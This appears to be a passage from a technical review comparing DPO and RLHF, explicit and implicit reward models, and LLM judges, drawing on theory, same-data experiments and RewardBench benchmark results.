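Yang and colleagues focus on bad reference models. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer 10% of the time and a worse one 90% of the time, with a reward gap of 1 and β set to 1. The optimal policy still gives the worse answer 77% of the time, even though its implicit reward ranks the two answers correctly. RLHF has the same problem because it aims at the same policy as DPO.

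In their main theorem, Yang and colleagues go further and claim that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives whenever the best policy still prefers the worse answer. They argue that DPO keeps pushing the chosen answer up relative to the reference model. That conclusion is doubtful for labels that follow Bradley–Terry. With a reward gap of 1, the worse answer wins 27% of the comparisons, and training on those pairs pushes the policy the other way. The two effects balance when the implicit reward gap reaches 1, which is also where RLHF ends up. The algebra above never assumed that the best policy prefers the better answer. Their remedy, a constraint that the policy must prefer the chosen answer, is better understood as a change to the goal than as a repair to the derivation.

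### When the model cannot express the reward

The derivation assumes that the policy can take on any set of probabilities. Real language models have far more possible answers than weights, so adjusting the probability of one answer changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that, among the rewards such a policy can express, DPO finds the one whose predictions are closest to the true preferences, with each pair of answers counted in proportion to how often the dataset compares it. The result therefore depends on which comparisons the developer happened to collect, unless the policy can express the true reward.

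Gopalan and colleagues use an example with three answers, whose rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and a policy with one adjustable number. The policy starts out giving each answer a third of the time. Raising the number makes the middle answer more likely and the best answer less likely, while the worst answer's weight stays fixed between the other two. Their proof is for large values of β, but the arithmetic is easy to follow with β at 1.

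| Policy | Best answer | Middling answer | Worst answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare middling with worst | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare best with middling | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 1.20 |
| RLHF with the correct reward | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

In the second row, every label is accurate and the supply of labels is unlimited. The middling answer beats the worst one in these pairs, and the policy can reflect this only by raising its one number, which also makes the best answer less likely. Training on accurate preferences therefore leaves the policy worse than no training would. The starting policy gives every answer a good share of the probability, so Gopalan and colleagues also conclude that good coverage by the reference model isn't enough to prevent this failure in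 DPO.

RLHF does well here because the example gives it a correct reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods when the reward model, the policy model or both are limited in what they can express, still with unlimited data. If the reward model can express the true reward but the policy model can't express the ideal policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the reward model is limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because RLHF trains the policy on a faulty reward model. If both models are limited in exactly the same way, the methods tie, so in the example, a reward model with the same single adjustable number would have led RLHF to the same bad policy as DPO. If they are limited in different ways, either method can do better.

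These results don't show which case describes a real chatbot. Shi and colleagues point out that OpenAI's InstructGPT paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. That might mean the reward model was weak, but a reward may also need far less capacity than a policy. They tested the predictions on GPT-2 Large, a small model by current standards. RLHF did better than a version of DPO that keeps sampling new answers when they froze half the policy's layers, and did worse when they froze most of the reward model.

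Gopalan and colleagues also propose a fix, AuxDPO. It gives each response in the training data an extra adjustable number, which can absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express. They trained several models on UltraFeedback and measured how often each one gave the chosen response a higher probability on RewardBench 2. DPO raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 14% over the untuned model, and AuxDPO raised it by 32%. On the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, DPO lowered accuracy by 8%, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%. These results fit their diagnosis, but the comparison didn't include RLHF, so it doesn't measure how much a separate reward model would have helped.

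### Why a reward may be easier to learn than a policy

RLHF often does better than DPO in practice, which is puzzling if the two have the same solutions under ideal conditions. Training a reward model can only lose information from the preference pairs, and the answers the policy samples later contain no new human judgements. Swamy and colleagues investigated where the advantage comes from.

One experiment compared DPO with a method that uses an explicit reward model, by training Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model and the DPO policy started from the same model and learned from the same human preference pairs. In the method with a reward model, the policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model picked the best and worst, and the DPO loss trained the policy on this new pair. This method won clearly when GPT-4o judged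 the summaries. Both methods used DPO's loss, so the training algorithm doesn't explain the difference. The method with the reward model also improved a policy that DPO had already trained on the same human pairs.

Further tests weakened several explanations for the advantage. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the new summaries barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make the training problem easier. The advantage also remained when all the original pairs came from one model, so it didn't depend on the reward model learning from more varied data.

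Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn a simple rule for judging from relatively few pairs, and reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are best for some simple rule, while DPO has to search through all policies. Two results support this explanation. Explicit reward models were more accurate on unseen pairs than implicit ones, and a reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking the best of N summaries as one the same size as the policy.

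If the explanation is right, the advantage should also disappear on tasks where judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such tasks. The first was writing two-word summaries, which takes hardly any planning, and the reward model added about one percentage point at most. In the second, answers were scored by their overlap with a particular human summary, so anyone who knew how to judge an answer would also know what to write. The reward model added nothing there, but this result is less convincing than the first. The reward model had no access to the human summaries, so it may have failed to help just because it couldn't learn the score.

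The policy has more to learn than the reward model, even when answers are only two words long. Suppose the first word is X or Y and has no effect on the reward, while a good second word earns 1 and a bad one earns 0. The reference model follows X with a good word 90% of the time and Y with a good word 10% of the time. The reward model only has to recognise good second words. The best policy also has to make X about 2.2 times as likely relative to Y as it was in the reference model (with β at 1), because a good word follows X more often. So each of the policy's word choices combines the reward with a forecast of what the reference model would write next.

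Shi and colleagues prove a theorem about how this affects the amount of data each method needs. In their two-token task, each response has d measurable features, and only k of them affect the reward from the first token. After n comparisons, the error of a reward model trained to rely on a small set of features shrinks in proportion to k log d / n. The forecasts mix the features together, so DPO's error can't shrink faster than d / n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, k log d is about 69 and d is 1,000, so the reward model would need roughly a fourteenth as much data as DPO, ignoring constant factors.

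The assumptions are narrow. The favourable rate applies to a method that searches for the best small set of features, which is generally impractical when there are many features. For the practical alternative, Shi and colleagues prove only an error proportional to the square root of k log d / n. Their lower limit for DPO applies only when n is at least on the order of d². At that size, the square root is larger than d / n, so the stated rates don't prove that the practical method has an advantage. Developers of ordinary reward models use neither procedure, and the theorem doesn't extend directly to responses of three or more tokens.

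The experiments are more encouraging than the proof. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large both as an explicit reward model and with DPO, on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs labelled for safety or general quality, and explicit rewards did better than implicit ones as the data shrank. Razin and colleagues (2025) instead attribute the weakness of implicit rewards to their sensitivity to wording. The results so far give some support to Lambert's proposal to train a reward model just to study the preference data. If explicit rewards need fewer pairs, they should give an auditor a clearer picture of a small dataset, even one that a company bought for DPO.

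### One score for people who disagree

The results so far assume that there is a true reward to find. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) ask what a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss learns when labellers disagree for reasons the dataset doesn't record. They call these reasons hidden context, which can include a labeller's income, the instructions they received or the day of the week.

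They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from a paragraph about the grants and the other 20% gain ten. Including the paragraph produces an average gain of 1.2 units per user, but it loses 80% of the comparisons. The fitted score therefore favours leaving it out, and the labels don't record how much the paragraph mattered to the minority.

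With more than two answers, the fitted scores don't always follow majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the dataset compares all pairs equally often, the scores rank answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each answer wins against the others. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, an average of 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. B gets the highest score even though most labellers prefer A to B. If C weren't in the dataset, A would get the highest score.

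A group of labellers that understands this system has a reason to misreport its preferences. If the 60% claim to rank the answers A, C, B, then B's average drops to 40% and A wins with 60%. Nobody could detect the misreporting from the fitted scores.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit, even with unlimited data. The ranking is correct if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, but the Pell Grant case shows how easily that condition fails. Developers would have to collect other data, such as ratings of how much each answer helps. DPO has the same limitation, even though it drops the reward model, because it minimizes the same loss on the same pooled labels.

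Developers can use comparisons to find out where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues changed the reward model to output a range of plausible scores for each answer. They tested it on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, in which labellers judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but they withheld from the model which criterion applied to each pair. The answers themselves could account for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness pairs and 77% for the harmlessness pairs, but only 53% when they combined the two. The drop shows that the model had detected the conflict between the two criteria.

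They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Another version of the new model, with scores taken from the bottom of each answer's range, did so 13% of the time, though this lowered its accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. When scores weren't taken from the bottom of the range, it preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time. The range is also useful for auditing, because an ordinary score near zero could mean that everyone finds an answer mediocre or that people strongly disagree about it.

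### Why LLM judges have no such equivalence

DPO and an explicit reward model are linked because both fit the same formula to the same preference pairs. A prompted LLM judge isn't fitted to those pairs, so the link doesn't extend to it. If the judge gives each answer a numerical score, a developer can use the scores as the reward in the RLHF objective, and the formula for the best policy still applies. An auditor could then recover the scores from the ideal policy, up to a constant for each prompt, but would learn nothing about how the judge arrived at them.

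A judge that picks the better of two answers may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these choices, because A would have to score higher than itself. People's preferences can also form such cycles, especially when developers pool different people's votes, and Swamy and colleagues note that no Bradley–Terry reward can represent them. An explicit reward model or a DPO policy will still impose a consistent ranking on such data, whereas a pairwise judge reproduces the cycle.

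Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens. They had judges compare answers from three chatbots at a time, running each pair in both orders and averaging the results. GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent in this way on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three chatbots were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23%. Both judges are now old, and the gap between them suggests that stronger ones may be more consistent. Careful prompting seems to help little, since *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier efforts with six prompt templates brought only limited improvement.

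When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all prompts, they found no cycles among the chatbots. Cycles are therefore a smaller problem for leaderboards than for training, where the policy learns from verdicts on individual prompts.

Suppose a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.73. The Bradley–Terry scores that best fit these verdicts are all equal, so a reward model trained on them would show no preference. A developer could instead avoid scores and look for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as the usual goal in research on learning without rewards. Here that policy gives each answer a third of the time. An auditor who saw only that policy couldn't tell whether the judge had strong circular preferences or none.

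## Experiments that train both kinds of reward on the same data

In theory, an explicit reward model and a DPO policy can learn the same preferences from the same pairs. Shi and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues compared the two in small experiments to support their theories. Two other groups focused on this comparison, training copies of one language model both ways and measuring their accuracy on unseen pairs. Both found explicit rewards more accurate in most tests, but one also found DPO's implicit rewards much more accurate on mathematics and code.

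### Familiar and unfamiliar data

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic comparison, using Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model on one of three datasets: Anthropic's helpful and harmless pairs, UltraFeedback, or votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots. They then tested it on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets, which included summaries and long answers to factual questions. After tuning the two methods separately, they used one pass through the data for explicit rewards and two for DPO.

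On familiar data the two methods performed about equally, with the explicit reward ahead in 52% of runs. On unfamiliar data it was ahead in over 90% of runs, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst. A lead on familiar data also did not hold on unfamiliar data. When Gemma-7B was trained on Anthropic's pairs, the implicit reward was more accurate on held-out pairs from that dataset (75.3% vs. 71.7%) but less accurate on the other datasets (66.3% vs. 68.3%).

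The 90% figure seems to be based on each run's average over the unfamiliar datasets. For Gemma-2B, Lin and colleagues also report results for each dataset, and the explicit reward won 11 of those 15 comparisons. It lost by about a point when they trained on Arena and tested on UltraFeedback or Nectar, another set of chat pairs. It won by about five points when they trained on Anthropic's pairs and tested on Nectar or Arena.

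They also tested new prompts and new answers separately, again with Gemma-2B. For new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. For new answers, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but generated answers with two versions of Llama 3 8B and labelled them with GPT-4. The explicit reward was more accurate in both tests.

How well a reward transfers also depends on the training pairs. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes simple explicit reward models, each trained on 10,000 pairs from one of four datasets and tested on UltraFeedback. Good accuracy required both large score differences between answers and training comparisons that connected to the test comparisons, and a dataset could have only one of these.

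### Why wording affects an implicit reward

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause of the gap. They worked out how one training step on one preference pair changes the reward of another answer. To simplify the algebra, they assumed that training adjusts only the final layer, so each text's hidden state stays fixed.

For an explicit reward, the result is short:

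change in the new answer's reward = η × g × h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and h is the hidden state at the end of an answer. The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The factor g lies between 0 and 1 and is largest when the model still ranks the pair wrongly.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with "yes" at (1, 0) and "no" at (−1, 0). Training on a pair in which "yes" beats "no" pushes rewards in the direction of the difference between them, (2, 0). If "certainly" is at (0.8, 0.6) and "nope" is at (−0.8, 0.6), their dot products with (2, 0) are 1.6 and −1.6, so the reward of "certainly" rises and that of "nope" falls, although neither word was in the training pair. An answer's words affect the formula only through its hidden state, and language models tend to give texts with similar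 meanings similar hidden states.

An implicit reward adds up log-ratios over tokens, so its formula compares every token of the new answer with every token of the training pair. For each comparison with the chosen response, the step changes the new answer's reward in proportion to

ρ × similarity of the hidden states just before the two tokens

The rejected response contributes the same kind of term with the opposite sign. The factor ρ depends on the exact tokens:

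ρ = (1 if the tokens match, otherwise 0) − P(new token in the training token's place) − P(training token in the new token's place) + overlap

The overlap is the product of the probabilities that the model gives a token in the two places, summed over the vocabulary.

Suppose that in two places a model assigns probability 0.5 to "yes" and 0.4 to "certainly", and spreads the rest thinly over other words. The overlap is about 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. If the chosen response and the new answer both have "yes" there, ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.41 = 0.41, and this term raises the new answer's reward. If the new answer has "certainly" instead, ρ is −0.4 − 0.5 + 0.41 = −0.49, and the term lowers its reward. The probabilities in each place must add up to 1, so training a DPO policy to say "yes" can lower the implicit reward of an answer that says "certainly", even though the two words mean the same thing here.

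Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for words that never occur in the training responses. Their theorem assumes fixed hidden states, training responses one token long, a small enough learning rate, and a training set that both kinds of reward can fit perfectly. If the test answers are also single, unseen tokens, the implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 50% throughout training. The explicit reward eventually ranks correctly every test pair that is ranked correctly by the line separating the hidden states of chosen and rejected training responses by the widest margin.

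The implicit reward scores 50% because the final layer has a separate row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Training on a pair of "yes" and "no" changes only the rows for those two words. "Certainly" and "nope" may both become less likely, but by the same factor, so their implicit rewards stay tied, and a tie counts as half right. The explicit reward can get this pair right, but it would get it wrong if the hidden states didn't place "certainly" near "yes".

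### The agree/disagree test

To check this with longer answers and all weights trainable, Razin and colleagues took statements from a personality questionnaire for language models and wrote four ways to agree and four ways to disagree. For example, "A truthful reply is yes" was a chosen response and "My judgement: no" was a rejected one. They trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 80 prompts, then replaced the answers with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

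Both kinds of reward scored 100% on the original answers, even with new prompts. On the paraphrases, the explicit reward still scored 100%, but the implicit reward scored about 2%. The implicit reward almost always ranked disagreement above agreement, which is worse than a failure to transfer, since guessing would have scored 50%.

Part of this may come from the choice of phrases. Two of the four rejected responses began with "My", and so did every paraphrase that expressed agreement. Training made "My" a less likely opening, which would lower the implicit reward of the new agreeing answers regardless of the words that followed. Other paraphrases might have given a much better score. But a reward that depends on a shared first word is a poor guide to whether the model learned to prefer agreement. The explicit reward was trained on the same eight phrases and wasn't affected.

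The test is relevant to Lambert's check for political slant because an auditor's invented passages will usually contain words that were rare or absent in the training pairs. With a DPO model, the auditor would need to try many wordings of each passage to tell a learned viewpoint from a reaction to particular words.

### Chat, mathematics and code

Razin and colleagues then used ordinary preference data and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained both kinds of reward on either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. Both fitted the training pairs almost perfectly. To test the token-level shift, they used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase UltraFeedback's test answers or translate them into French and Spanish. Other tests came from the mathematics and code parts of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench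 2.

They also trained a simple generative reward model. Its input is the prompt and answer followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the reward is the probability it gives to "Yes". It generates no reasoning. The table gives average accuracy over the six models.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Generative | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
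| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased answers | 68.7% | 66.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback | Answers in French | 64.5% | 66.0% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Answers in Spanish | 66.2% | 67.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 49.7% | 73.7% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 56.5% | 59.3% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 78.6% | 83.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
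| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 91.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback, average of four versions | 48.1% | 54.3% | 46.1% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 64.5% | 74.0% |

After chat training, the explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit one on ordinary chat pairs and on all three reworded versions. Its average accuracy on the reworded versions was 66.5%, compared with 60.2% for the implicit reward. The generative reward model did about as well as the explicit one, which fits the theory, because its reward also depends mainly on the hidden state of the whole text.

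But the explicit reward lost 8.7 points when the answers were reworded, and the implicit reward lost 4.4. The gap between them narrowed, so these figures don't show that rewording harms implicit rewards more. Razin and colleagues also attribute the gap on the original test answers to implicit rewards' sensitivity to wording, since an unseen answer usually expresses familiar content in new words. That is plausible, but it means the paraphrases add little evidence of their own. The mathematics results are stronger evidence. After training on RewardMATH, both rewards scored about 97% on its test pairs, but on RewardBench's mathematics problems the explicit reward scored 98.8% and the implicit one scored close to chance.

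After chat training, the result reversed under domain shift, with implicit rewards averaging 72.0% and explicit rewards 62.1%. Most of the difference came from RewardBench mathematics, where explicit rewards performed close to chance, while the two tied on RewardMATH. The implicit reward's advantage on code was smaller but more consistent. Across six models and three random seeds, it won 13 of 18 comparisons after chat training and tied the other five. After mathematics training, it won 16 of 18. On Llama 3.1 8B, the general pattern also held with different learning rates and values of β.

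Razin and colleagues predicted that explicit rewards would lose their advantage under domain shift, but they leave open why implicit rewards should be better. The result gives auditors a reason not to assume that the explicit reward is always the better record of what a model learned from the preference pairs. On this evidence, someone who trained on a small set of chat pairs and wanted to rank computer programs would do better with the implicit reward.

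Lin and colleagues also tested Gemma-2B on RewardBench's reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and code. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward led by 83.0% to 71.7%, the opposite of what Razin and colleagues found. It also led after training on Anthropic's pairs, but after training on Arena the implicit reward led by 73.6% to 62.0%. Lin and colleagues used roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, about 50 times as many as Razin and colleagues, so the implicit reward's lead in Razin and colleagues' results may be confined to small training sets. But the base models and training schedules also differed, and neither group tested this explanation by varying the amount of data.

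Razin and colleagues' test sets had only 200 pairs each, so a gap of three points, as in French, could easily change with another sample. The 22-point gap in mathematics is much too large to be explained by the choice of sample. A more serious limit is that neither group used models larger than 8 billion parameters. The results may not carry over to much larger models, whose hidden states could represent unfamiliar wording or tasks better.

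### Judging an answer without being able to write it

Swamy and colleagues' explanation for RLHF's better policies is that judging an answer is simpler than writing one. Razin and colleagues tested whether this also explains the gap in accuracy.

They first proved that an implicit reward can separate correct answers from incorrect ones without making the correct answers common. It can score every correct answer at least δ higher than every incorrect one while raising the total probability of correct answers, relative to the reference model, by no more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ at 1 and β at 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model gave a correct answer one time in a trillion, the policy could rank answers perfectly and still give a correct one only about once in 45 million attempts.

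Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles in their experiment, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. A proposed route is easy to check by looking up each connection, but no known method finds such routes efficiently in all large networks. The researchers trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward scored the valid route higher 99.3% of the time, and the explicit reward did so 98.0% of the time. The DPO policy never produced a valid route when asked for one through each of the 1,200 networks.

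This is good evidence that learning to judge answers with DPO doesn't require learning to write them. As Razin and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues' account of trained policies, because a policy that can't write good answers is of little use however well its implicit reward ranks them.

Razin and colleagues also tested two smaller differences between the methods. An implicit reward uses the hidden states throughout an answer, while an explicit one uses only the last, so they trained an explicit reward on the average of all the hidden states. Only the implicit reward uses a reference model, so they also trained a version without it. The original pattern remained in both cases, so sensitivity to exact tokens is the best-supported explanation so far.

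### Replication with known preferences

With human labels, nobody knows the true probability that people prefer one answer to another. To work with known probabilities, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, trained a "gold" reward model on Anthropic's data and used it to relabel the pairs according to the Bradley–Terry formula. They trained explicit and implicit rewards from the same Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The explicit reward's preference probabilities were closer to the true ones. It was also better at picking the best and worst answers from sets of 2 to 16 new answers to a prompt.

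The comparison favours explicit rewards in two ways. First, the labels came from a model of the same form as the explicit reward model, with one score per answer. Second, Zhang and colleagues say the training settings were the same for both, but their appendix lists a learning rate ten times higher for the explicit reward, with one pass through the data in each case. Some of the implicit reward's errors could therefore be due to too little training.

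In another test, Zhang and colleagues assigned the training labels at random. The implicit reward memorised the labels, while the explicit reward stayed at chance. They link this to the size of the final layer, which has about 2,000 weights in the 1.4-billion-parameter explicit model and about 103 million in the implicit one. This explanation is weaker if training also adjusts the much larger network underneath, which either reward could use to memorise labels. The result still suggests that DPO fits noise faster, which would matter to an auditor studying what a small, messy dataset teaches.

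They also compared an explicit reward with LLM judges, this time using another language model's verdicts as the ground truth. The explicit reward agreed with those verdicts 82.4% of the time, a judge trained on the same task 68.3%, and a judge that had only a prompt 52.2%. Both judges used Gemma-2B, which is very weak by current standards and differs from the explicit reward's base model, so we can infer little from this result about how a strong judge would compare.

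Other recent evidence, though less controlled, also favors explicit reward models. On *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a public benchmark of differing user preferences, an explicit reward model from the Tülu 3 family scored 62.7% and its DPO counterpart scored 55.4%.

### Using each reward to label new answers

Accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't measure the quality of a policy trained with the reward. Razin and colleagues found that explicit rewards differed more between the two answers in a pair than implicit rewards did, which might help training. On UltraFeedback's test pairs, the average difference was 1.01 standard deviations for explicit rewards and 0.81 for implicit ones. Some of the same researchers had earlier proved that small differences in reward can slow reinforcement learning.

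Lin and colleagues tested the effect on a policy more directly, with iterative DPO. They started from a Gemma-2B policy already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. They then ran much the same procedure as Swamy and colleagues twice, using a reward to pick the best and worst of eight new answers to each prompt for further DPO training. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares the policy's answers with GPT-4's, the length-corrected win rate rose from 10.09% to 13.86% with the explicit reward and to 11.13% with the implicit reward.

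Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, got much larger gains from implicit rewards with a similar procedure. They began with two DPO-trained models, Zephyr 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt. The implicit reward strongly favoured long answers, and its top-ranked answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than its bottom-ranked ones. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward for each character, set so that the average difference in length almost vanished. They also mixed some of the original preference pairs into the new data, so that the policy wouldn't drift too far by learning from its own errors.

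After two rounds, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr and from 18.2% to 27.6% for Llama. When Chen and colleagues instead prompted each model to judge its own answers, the win rates rose to only 14.1% and 21.8% after two rounds. The models judged answers in whole-number scores from 0 to 5, which may have been too coarse to separate good answers.

The length penalty accounted for most of the gain. One round raised Zephyr's win rate by 0.6 points with neither the penalty nor the original pairs, and by 6.2 points with the penalty alone. The smaller gain is close to the 0.9 points that Lin and colleagues got from their first round with an implicit reward, so part of the weakness they found in that reward may have been an uncorrected preference for length. Their explicit reward had no length correction either, though, and it still did better. Chen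 and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds.

They also trained an explicit reward model from the same base model as Zephyr and on the same 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, then compared its reward and Zephyr's implicit reward with GPT-4o's preferences on 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o more often, 69.8% of the time compared with 62.4% for the explicit one. An outside reward model trained on 555,000 pairs agreed 65.6% of the time.

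A gap of 7.4 points on 500 pairs is unlikely to be chance, and a DPO policy may well be better at ranking its own answers than those from other sources. But the test pairs came from the dataset that Chen and colleagues had built by taking the answers with the highest and lowest implicit reward out of 16, after correcting for length. This selected pairs with a large difference in implicit reward, whereas the explicit reward played no part in the selection. A random sample of Zephyr's answers would have been a fairer test.

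Zhang and colleagues used an explicit reward without sampling new answers. Ordinary DPO treats each label as certain. In their method, the explicit reward first estimates the probability that the chosen response is really better, say 0.73, and the policy trains partly towards that probability. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 82.7% of comparisons, against 78.6% for ordinary DPO, with the gold reward model deciding the winners. Using an implicit reward to estimate the probabilities instead gave a worse policy.

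An explicit reward trained on bad labels can also make a policy much worse. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the labels, ordinary DPO still beat the starting model in 52% of comparisons. Three rounds of iterative DPO, with an explicit reward choosing the best and worst answers, won 17%, because each round trained the policy on the reward's mistaken choices as if they were certain. Their method, which kept the reward's uncertainty, won 54%.

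## Benchmark results on accuracy, consistency and bias

The same-data experiments compared the methods fairly, but they used small models and often only a few hundred test pairs. Benchmarks cover many more systems, including some that developers use. The systems differ in size, base model and training data as well as in method, so benchmarks are better for ranking particular reward models and judges than for explaining why one kind does better.

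### RewardBench and the comparison with DPO

Until 2024, developers mostly tested reward models on held-out pairs from older preference datasets, such as Anthropic's. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that accuracy on those pairs levels off between 60% and 70% because labellers often disagree about them. It introduced RewardBench, a set of nearly 3,000 pairs with a checkable reason to prefer one answer, such as a bug in the other answer's code.

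The main measure is accuracy, and random guessing would score 50%. The pairs cover ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The older preference datasets form a fifth category, which counts at half weight. In many of the hard chat pairs, the rejected answer is well written but addresses a slightly different question.

The best explicit reward model, ArmoRM, scored 89.0, while Tülu 2 DPO 70B, one of the best DPO models, scored 76.1. The gap was wider on the older preference datasets, where ArmoRM got 74.3% right and the DPO model 52.8%, barely better than guessing. But ArmoRM was built on Llama 3 and the DPO model on the older Llama 2, and they were trained on different data, so the difference in method may account for only part of the gap.

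DPO models also scored highest in some categories. On one set of pairs where the rejected answer was off-topic, the DPO-trained Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 83.6%, while the explicit reward models ArmoRM and Starling-RM-34B scored 67.9% and 31.3%. Starling evidently ranked answers by something other than whether they addressed the question.

The safety pairs are a simple form of audit. UltraRM-13B, an explicit model, preferred a refusal to a dangerous answer only 18% of the time. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat did so 93% of the time, but when a harmless request merely sounded dangerous, it correctly preferred the answer over the refusal only 42% of the time.

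### RewardBench 2

By 2025 the leading models had nearly solved parts of RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of them are unpublished questions from real chatbot users, which models are less likely to have seen during training than questions from a public test.

Most prompts come with one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the model has to score the correct one highest. There are six categories, which count equally:

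- **Factuality** pairs an accurate answer with ones that contain errors, often small and deep in the text. Two language models had to agree on the labels.
- **Precise instruction following** adds a requirement such as "Answer without the letter u", which a program checks.
- **Mathematics** covers questions from school geometry to university calculus. The researchers checked every example by hand.
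- **Safety** tests whether the model prefers a suitable refusal, for instance to a request for instructions on building a tattoo gun at home.
- **Focus** uses wrong answers that drift from the question. For a prompt about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, one wrong answer describes the environmental effects.
- **Ties** has many correct answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow". The model should score every correct colour above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the gaps among the right ones.

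Models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Some of the drop comes from the format, which requires a model to score the correct answer above three wrong answers instead of one. If a model does this for any single wrong answer 93% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will do it for all three only about 80% of the time.

The table gives scores for some of the leading models in the 2025 paper.

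| Model | Type | Average | Factuality | Instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Explicit | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit, Qwen 2.5 72B | Judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
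| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Explicit | 76.1 | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 88.3 |

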